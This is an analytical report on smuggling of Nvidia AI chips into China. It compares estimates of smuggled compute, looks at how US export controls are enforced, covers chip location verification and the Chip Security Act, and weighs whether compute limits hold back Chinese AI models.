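This is because Epoch AI averaged individual results from the two simulations, not their medians. Both simulations occasionally produce very high totals, and averaging lets those totals raise more of the combined results. For example, if each method were equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, each would have a median of 500,000. The nine possible pairs of results would have averages, in thousands, of 300, 400, 400, 500, 650, 650, 750, 750 and 1,000. The median of those averages is 650,000.

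Averaging also narrows the range, because the average is extreme only when both methods give extreme results in the same direction. The combined interval therefore starts at 290,000, while the separate ones start at 180,000 and 230,000. This narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors tend to differ. If Epoch AI had picked one method at random for each result, the median would have been between 530,000 and 700,000 and the interval would have been wider. The range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably too narrow.

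### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covers two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy chips in fairly small quantities from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large quantities directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some of the chips on to China.

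ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. It estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a 90% range from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI compared the three estimates and found that they are closer in number of chips than in computing power.

| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
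| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 159,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 1.71 |

For 2025, Epoch AI's chip count is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, and its estimate of computing power is 54% higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes fewer old A100s than CNAS does.

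ChinaTalk's own total counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, even though some were A100s, and adds 312,000 for 2025. With the table's conversion, the total would be about 415,000. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but it shows why chip counts can be misleading. A hundred thousand A100s would have about an eighth of the computing power of the same number of B200s.

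### Why their agreement is weak evidence

The three estimates are not independent. Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese market partly on CNAS's work, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's total. Epoch AI thanks both CNAS authors and ChinaTalk's analyst for feedback. All three estimates rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, so a mistake in one investigation could affect them all.

Epoch AI's two methods also share evidence. Five of its 12 diversion cases also appear in its list of sales inside China, and some of the servers the Financial Times described may be the same ones prosecutors later described in the Super Micro case. Epoch AI does not add the two totals, so the overlap doesn't count chips twice, but it does make the methods more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

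The diversion list may also count some of the chips in the Singapore case twice, which would inflate its total by about 8,300. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% multiplies any error in the known cases by four, so this one would grow to about 33,000 chips.

Individual news stories can change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026. Many of the allegations behind these estimates, including most of those in the Super Micro case, remain unproved.

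### Smuggled chips as a share of China's compute

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of lawfully imported and Chinese-made chips at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gives a total of about 1.86 million, 35% of them smuggled. Across Epoch AI's range of estimates for smuggled chips, that share would run from about 19% to 57%.

ChinaTalk's figures give a lower share. It estimates that China has about 452,000 H100-equivalents from smuggling, 460,000 from lawful imports and 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers. Smuggled chips would then provide a quarter of the compute in China, almost as much as lawful imports. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up only about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%, and 6% of the inference capacity.

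Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in response to a report that the Israeli security firm Lava had found 32 B300 chips on China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava could not tell where the chips were. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's AI chips, but that was about as much computing power as the American AI company xAI had at the time, and it matters far more to China than to Nvidia.

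China's AI activity offers a possible check on the supply estimates. A second ChinaTalk analysis calculated that Chinese companies would need a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents to train and run their models. It then assumed that only 20% of the stock was in use at any time, which raised the total to 2.8 million. That matches the supply estimate, and ChinaTalk says its analysts compared results only after they had finished. But the match is weak evidence of smuggling because it depends on the assumed rate of use. At 40%, the total would be 1.4 million, and lawful imports and Chinese-made chips could supply nearly all of it.

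Later statistics may not be independent confirmation either. On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its data on who owns AI chips, according to its *Changelog*. Any total for China's compute calculated from those data therefore includes the smuggling estimate.

### What the totals leave out

Smuggling estimates exclude chips rented in other countries, which ChinaTalk puts at about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its figure for smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar share, 52%. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate.

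These counts also leave out foreign parts in Chinese chips. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei Ascend chips as Chinese production, although TSMC may have made most of the dies. Counting those chips as leakage would add more than Epoch AI's entire central estimate for smuggling. Epoch AI's 12 cases also include no converted gaming cards.

The totals also leave out smuggling before 2024, which was probably small because Chinese companies could still lawfully buy the A800 and H800 for most of 2023. That year, IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China* described smuggling as happening only "to a limited extent".

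Other omissions cause the totals to overstate usable compute. Some smuggled chips will have broken down, and others may be sitting in a dealer's warehouse. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large groups of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

### New evidence in 2026

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025, which provide evidence independent of court cases and interviews with dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, because exporters have a reason to hide the servers from Malaysian customs, but importers have much less reason to hide them from the Chinese authorities.

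The $3.2 billion gap equals the price of about 100,000 chips at the average price in the Super Micro case. If the Chinese records reflect black-market prices, which are 1.5 to 2 times as high, the number falls to between 50,000 and 70,000. Part of the gap may also have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can appear in Chinese records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysian records as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. Still, a gap this large supports the view that smuggling through Malaysia is substantial.

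In November, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* made a much larger allegation, linking at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive. Two people who know her said she had helped arrange the shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to Grunewald. Most were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*.

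It is unclear how many of these chips entered China. *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power, and that the report by the Korean broadcaster YTN did not establish how much hardware reached the country. Some of the chips may also be the same ones Megaspeed bought. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

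Even if the allegation is true and all 240,000 chips are new to Epoch AI's list, total smuggling may not be higher than Epoch AI thought. The known cases would rise from 282,000 to about 522,000 H100-equivalents, and dividing by 25% again would give a total of 2.1 million. But finding such a large scheme would also mean that investigators had found a larger share of the smuggling. If the true total was 660,000 all along, they would now have found 79% of it.

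Other new evidence points to a lower total. Grunewald reports that Nvidia visited more Megaspeed warehouses and later said it had identified "substantially" all of the company's chips, though it did not say how many it found there. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right and none of the missing 50,000 went to China, the rough calculation that gave 600,000 would give about 430,000. The December indictment makes it harder to assume that no Megaspeed servers went to China, but does not give a number.

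No one appears to have published a full estimate for 2026 yet. Epoch AI thought when it released its study in April that looser controls and the exposure of several large operations might reduce smuggling. But only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland under American licences, by Grunewald's estimate, and the high price of Blackwell servers there in October gave smugglers a strong reason to keep supplying them.

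## Why the controls are hard to enforce

The United States can enforce its chip controls through prevention, detection and deterrence. Prevention means stopping a chip before it leaves for a forbidden buyer, and it depends on sellers checking their customers and refusing doubtful orders. Detection means finding out that a chip has gone to the wrong place, which takes inspectors, informants or a way to locate the chip. Deterrence means convincing would-be smugglers that they will lose more than they gain. Investigators must catch enough of them, courts must be able to reach them, and penalties must be larger than the profits.

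### BIS's budget and staff

The enforcement unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). It had 25 officials stationed abroad, about twice the 12 export control officers reported a year earlier in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). BIS as a whole had $235 million and requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Torres' *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The request would give the enforcement unit $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. It is unclear how much of the request Congress has approved.

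In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed more than 45,000 licence applications worth over $500 billion, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). Its officers also made more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries to try to confirm who was using a product and for what. According to the amendment, BIS had only 11 officers abroad in 2025. If 11 people made all those checks, each made about 127 a year, or one every two working days, often in countries where none of them was based. AI chips are only part of the work, since BIS also controls exports of machine tools, chemicals and some firearms.

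The licence figures also leave out most AI servers sent to Southeast Asia, because until November 2026 those shipments typically needed no licence. Many of them now do, so BIS has more applications to review. Its licensing office had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247 over the same period. GAO also found that BIS had done no long-term planning of its overall staffing since 2016, so it is hard to tell whether even 669 enforcement positions would be enough.

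Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves in fines. In fiscal 2025 the enforcement unit cost $87 million, and its cases produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. That seems to support him, but a few large settlements make up most of such totals, so they are a poor guide to how much one more agent would bring in. An agent who persuades a company to cancel a suspicious order also brings in no money, but may do more good than one who wins a fine two years later.

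### What a seller has to know

A company that ships a restricted chip to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. But if a company lawfully sells servers to a Malaysian buyer who then sends them to China, the seller's liability usually depends on whether it knew what the buyer would do.

US export rules define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The government can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided finding out. A criminal conviction is harder to obtain because prosecutors must prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

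A seller must screen its customers against the government's lists and watch for warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. If it finds none, it can generally rely on what the customer says. For example, if a firm with a 1-megawatt power supply orders 500 AI servers that together need 5 megawatts, the mismatch is a red flag, and the seller must get an explanation before shipping. If the customer produces a convincing forged lease for a larger building, the seller has probably done its duty. But if a manager tells the sales staff to stop asking about electricity, a court could treat the seller as if it had known the truth.

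This standard protects honest companies that customers deceive, but it also gives a less scrupulous seller a reason not to check its customers closely. Investigators need emails, messages or a cooperative witness to show what people inside the company suspected. A careful smuggler would leave no such written evidence, but in one case that Gerut describes, a defendant allegedly texted his partner not to mention China.

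Customer checks stop some orders. In the same case, an unnamed company's compliance controls blocked an order for 750 servers worth $170 million, according to US authorities. *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), a CyberScoop opinion piece by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that Congress should require stricter checks at the point of sale. Burnham writes that export law is designed to keep chips from leaving the country and does not stop Chinese firms from buying them inside the United States. Stricter checks would make it riskier for sellers not to question their customers, but honest customers would also have to answer those questions.

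### Where American enforcement stops

Buying a smuggled Nvidia chip is not a crime in China, so the Chinese police have no reason to help American investigators find the buyer. US law applies to foreigners who illegally re-export chips, but they can't be tried until they are arrested, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Two of the four men charged in the Super Micro case, including one whom prosecutors added in December, are still fugitives.

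BIS officers have no police powers abroad and need the host government's consent to inspect a site. In China, officials arrange the visits, which gives a company time to prepare. But under a policy it adopted in October 2022, BIS can start restricting a company's imports from the United States if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it can move to put the company on the Entity List. These penalties are a serious threat to a manufacturer that needs American parts every month, but they matter little to a shell company that has already received and resold its servers.

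Investigations are also slow. David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said most take years to develop. The government generally has five years to bring a case, and Mackenzie (2026) proposed extending this to ten in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. More time would help prosecutors pursue complicated schemes, but a smuggled server may have done most of its useful work before anyone stands trial.

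### Whether smuggling pays

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to deter smuggling with fines. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China for 1.5 to 2 times that price, earning $50 million to $100 million before expenses. The maximum civil penalty for a deal this large is twice its value, or $200 million. If the smuggler has a 25% chance of being caught, the average penalty is:

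$200 million × 25% = $50 million

At the lower resale price, the smuggler would break even on average. At the higher price, the average gain would be $50 million. To eliminate that gain, investigators would have to catch half of all such smugglers, or Congress would have to double the penalty. If the government could collect only half of the penalty it imposed, the smuggler's average cost would fall to $25 million and smuggling would be profitable at either price.

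The 25% chance of detection is a rough assumption, based on Epoch AI's guess about how much smuggled computing power investigators and journalists have found. Journalists can expose a smuggler who is never punished, so the chance of punishment is probably lower. But a smuggler who did five deals, each with an independent 25% chance of detection, would have a 76% chance of being caught at least once, and investigators could then look into the earlier deals.

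The calculation also leaves out prison sentences, which can reach 20 years for a criminal violation. Prison should matter more than a fine to a broker who lives in California, but a broker in Shenzhen who never travels abroad has little reason to fear either.

### The penalties so far

Established companies received the largest recent penalties, for exporting software, equipment or parts. None of the four penalties in the table was for smuggling AI servers.

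| Company | Penalty | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Shipping chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List |
| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Exporting chip-design technology to Entity List organisations |
| Bosch | $36 million | Diversion of microelectronics and car software to a company on the Entity List |
| Exyte | $1.5 million | Failing to prevent transfers to listed organisations within a country |

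Applied Materials paid the legal maximum of $252 million, twice the value of its illegal shipments. If about half the value of those shipments was profit, the penalty was four times what the company gained. A company considering the same violation would still expect to profit if it thought its chance of being caught was below 25%. The penalty was also less than 1% of Applied Materials' annual revenue of about $28 billion. But a listed company has other reasons to avoid such a case, including its reputation and the risk of losing permission to export.

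Kessler told Congress that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that companies had treated export violations as a cost of doing business. The increase should make large exporters more careful. BIS can collect from companies like Applied Materials because they have American bank accounts and licences to protect, but a shell company may have no assets left by the time BIS finds it.

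David Peters, BIS's head of export enforcement, wants higher penalties. According to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026), he told Congress that the maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, compared with up to $1.2 million per violation for military exports. Raising the fixed amount to $1.2 million would matter only for deals worth less than $600,000, or about two eight-chip servers, because twice the value of a larger deal is already more than $1.2 million. Raising the multiple from two to four would do more to deter large schemes, but only those run by people who can be made to pay.

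### Finding a chip after it has been sold

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought were likely to be diverted. A tracker can provide strong evidence in court that servers sold to a Malaysian company, for example, went to China. But investigators need to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and people in the trade told Reuters that they look for trackers.

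Location verification would check where chips are without physical inspection. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. The greatest possible distance to the chip is therefore:

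200 km per millisecond × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is no more than about 100 kilometres away, and a reply within 10 milliseconds means it is within about 1,000 kilometres. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

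Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. With a 5-millisecond limit, a chip in Johor could pass but one in Shenzhen could not. The method works less well near China's borders. Nanning, China, is only about 320 kilometres from Hanoi, so a 5-millisecond limit would not distinguish a chip in one city from a chip in the other. The test would need a shorter limit or a second server elsewhere.

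Location verification appears to work on existing chips. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* that two sources told Reuters Alphabet uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

Location verification still has weak points. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another device could answer in its place. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious test has to allow for the chip being farther away. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot answer. The method also does not show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting servers in Johor.

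A smuggler could keep a diverted chip from responding, but BIS would then know it was missing. If 2,000 chips at one data centre stopped responding in the same week, an inspector would have good reason to visit. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would also have failed the test, because a non-working copy cannot sign anything.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. The free software, introduced in 2025, lets data-centre operators monitor their chips and verify each chip's identity and location. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

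On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They can use the software's records in BIS audits. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with an office in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

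Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a small number given that Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The new requirement should raise the total considerably, but it does not appear to cover buyers that claim to be banks or universities, so a smuggler might avoid it by posing as one.

The tool also works only if customers keep it running. If a company secretly sells its servers, the new owner in Shenzhen will presumably remove the software, and Nvidia will have to notice the missing data and act on it. Nvidia can refuse to sell the company more chips, but a shell company formed for one order would lose little. Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

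### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The annual defence bill now includes it and two other export control bills (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

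The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on restricted chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department would choose which kinds of hardware, software or physical measures to accept. A regular audit of the buyer's data centre could be enough, so the law would not necessarily require any chip to report its location.

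This flexibility could weaken the law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows an auditor is coming can prepare the site. Rehman, who has no legal training, also considers the one-year deadline too long. Both criticisms seem fair, but the Commerce Department could address them by ordering surprise inspections and acting before the deadline.

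The semiconductor industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Foster's account alone would be weak evidence because he wants the bill to pass, but Fleet Intelligence makes it easy to believe.

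### Objections to location checks

#### Privacy and cost

Some customers will not want a chip company or the US government to know where their servers are. The check itself reveals little, because the chip only signs a number and the verifying server only times the reply, which requires no access to the customer's data or software. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, also says that chips already transmit extensive data about their temperature and power use. That is less reassuring, since a customer might want to turn off those reports too. For data centres deliberately kept offline, the bill allows on-site audits instead.

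The software may be cheap, but investigating its results would be expensive. If BIS monitored a million chips abroad and 1% failed to respond in a given month because of faults, repairs or power cuts, it would have to account for 10,000 chips. It could concentrate on sites where many chips stopped responding at the same time, but it would still need people to visit those sites.

Companies also complain about delays. Rudometkin said honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced further compliance requirements under the November export rule. Reliable location data might eventually reduce this burden by letting BIS approve new orders faster for customers whose chips had always stayed where they should.

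#### Security flaws

Any new function in a chip could contain a mistake that hackers exploit, and the risk is greatest if the function can also turn the chip off. Foster's original plan, as Reuters described it in 2025, would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. A flaw in such a system could also disable lawful users' servers, such as a hospital's. The draft bill dropped that idea. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and requires the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the new mechanisms do not create exploitable flaws.

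No law can guarantee secure software, so the industry has a reasonable case for testing before every exporter has to comply. But trade associations have asked for the technology to be validated "at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Nvidia could start with the chips Fleet Intelligence already covers and expand from there.

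#### Chinese distrust

Location checks could also make Chinese customers less willing to buy American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. If the US made tracking compulsory, the Chinese government would have another argument for buying from Huawei.

This would be a setback for those who want China to stay dependent on Nvidia. It matters less for smuggling, because the checks are mainly meant for chips sold to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Beijing was already limiting purchases of Nvidia's chips before Congress had passed any tracking law. Customers in other countries might also object, but few of them could find enough Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's.

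### Nvidia's account and its critics

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company's global team reviewed sales, investigated customers and looked for red flags (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. He also said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone.

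Nvidia's position has changed. In May 2026, a spokesperson told Gerut that diverted systems received no service or support and that "the enforcement mechanisms are rigorous and effective". By December, Nvidia had announced a new chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and was backing legislation on remote access. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company had previously opposed tighter controls. Nvidia announced these measures the day before Huang was due to begin appearing before Congress.

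Critics say Nvidia had little reason to ask where its chips went because not asking was so profitable. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an essay republished by ChinaTechNews, points to the company's accounts for fiscal 2025. Customers billed in Singapore provided $23.7 billion, or 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices.

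That explanation is plausible, since large companies often pay for equipment in one country and install it in another, and the gap is not evidence of smuggling. But investors and the public could not tell from Nvidia's reported sales where its chips had gone. Nvidia's compliance staff should have known much more, since they had delivery addresses and could visit customers.

The essay also argues that the US government is poorly placed to police Nvidia because it depends on the company. The Energy Department is building a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Washington takes a share of licensed sales to China. This is a conflict of interest, although it has not prevented the recent prosecutions or the November rule. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the banking committee, asked at the hearing whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual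 oversight", according to Hendrix's transcript.

Huang's statement about what Nvidia believed does not settle the legal issue, because a company can sincerely trust a customer and still ignore warning signs that the law requires it to investigate. No court has found that Nvidia ignored such signs. Fleet Intelligence could make it harder for Nvidia to use sincere belief as a defence in future. If thousands of a customer's chips stopped reporting and Nvidia shipped that customer more, prosecutors would have a record of what Nvidia could have known.

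## Whether chip limits hold back Chinese AI

The argument that chip controls hold back Chinese AI has three premises:

- The controls reduce the compute available to Chinese companies.
- Companies with less compute build weaker models or serve fewer users.
- China cannot make up the difference soon.

Chinese companies are clearly short of compute, in large part because of the controls. But the best public Chinese models have trailed American ones by months rather than years, because developers everywhere keep finding ways to do more with each chip. The shortage probably hurts Chinese companies' ability to serve users and run experiments more than their ability to train any single model.

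### American and Chinese compute

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site reporting on the same data. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models. These shares come mainly from customs records, which smugglers have reason to falsify, so China's true share may be somewhat higher.

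China's share is even smaller when measured by who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and this share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%, the equivalent of 5 million H100s. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled and rented chips.

ChinaTalk's estimates show how much leakage changes the comparison. They assume the United States had 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 75% of a world total of about 20 million.

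| Compute counted for China | H100-equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports and Chinese chips other than Huawei's | about 0.66 million | 23 times |
| The same, plus Huawei's chips | about 1.36 million | 11 times |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | about 1.82 million | 8 times |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | about 2.84 million | 5 times |

Smuggling and renting cut the American lead by about half, from 11 times to 5. TSMC made many of the dies in Huawei's chips, so without any leakage the lead would be between 11 and 23 times. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, which would put the lead between 3 and 8 times.

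An official Chinese figure roughly supports the estimate for chips inside China. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If the figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.82 million.

More restricted chips may have reached China than these estimates assume. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If an eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling through 2025. Some of those chips may have arrived in 2026, when American companies were also adding compute quickly.

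The difference is larger still between individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The size of a single site matters for the biggest training runs, which work best when all the chips are in one place.

### How much of the gap the controls explain

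The main objection is that American companies would have more compute even without controls, because they spend far more. According to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*, large American technology companies have spent over $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022, compared with roughly $67 billion for Chinese ones. The true Chinese figure is probably higher, since state telecoms companies and many smaller firms also build data centres. Chinese AI companies also have less income to spend. According to Epoch AI, the six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

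But spending is partly a result of the controls, since a company can't spend money on chips it isn't allowed to buy. By the autumn of 2026 Chinese companies had ordered about $70 billion of RTX Pro 5500s, the workstation cards that need no licence. That is more than Aberdeen's figure for all Chinese AI infrastructure spending since 2022. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so actual demand may be lower. Even so, the orders suggest that in 2026 large Chinese companies were limited more by chip supply than by money.

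Licence applications also suggest that chip limits hold back Chinese AI. Companies applied to sell China nearly four times as many AI chips as BIS approved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have raised the computing power inside China from about 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

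Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. Washington approved 879,000 H200s, but only about 40,000 of them have reached the mainland, in large part because China restricts imports. Without American controls, though, Beijing would be restricting a much larger flow of better chips, and Chinese companies would have had several years to buy them before the restrictions began.

### How far Chinese models trail

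Chinese language models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to an Epoch AI measurement reported by TIME. That average covers several years, so it can miss a recent change, and there appears to be no comparable measurement for late 2026.

Users see a smaller difference. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that relays figures from Stanford University's AI Index, puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. In early 2023 it was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. The recent figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Most people ask questions that a good model can already answer, so their votes don't show well which model could complete a week of difficult programming.

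Both measurements also cover only models that outsiders can use. If American companies keep their strongest models for internal work longer than Chinese companies do, the gap is wider than these measurements suggest.

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called a shortage of advanced chips their biggest constraint. Feith is a former National Security Council official who wants tighter controls, but the statements are easy to believe. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse disappointing results, but they also have reasons to hide one, since it worries investors and contradicts the government's message of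 self-reliance.

### Training one model and serving millions of users

A large Chinese company can probably find enough chips to train one very good model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers. An H100 running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take:

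10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

About 32,000 H100s, less than 2% of the compute ChinaTalk estimates is in China, could do that in three months. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia could do it in about a month.

Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), another user replies that "most" leaves room for a few larger models. If the largest took ten times as much, a Chinese company would need 320,000 H100s for three months, which would be very hard to find in one place.

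A company trains a model once, whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, but serving those users takes computing for every answer. An agent that works on a task for hours needs far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question.

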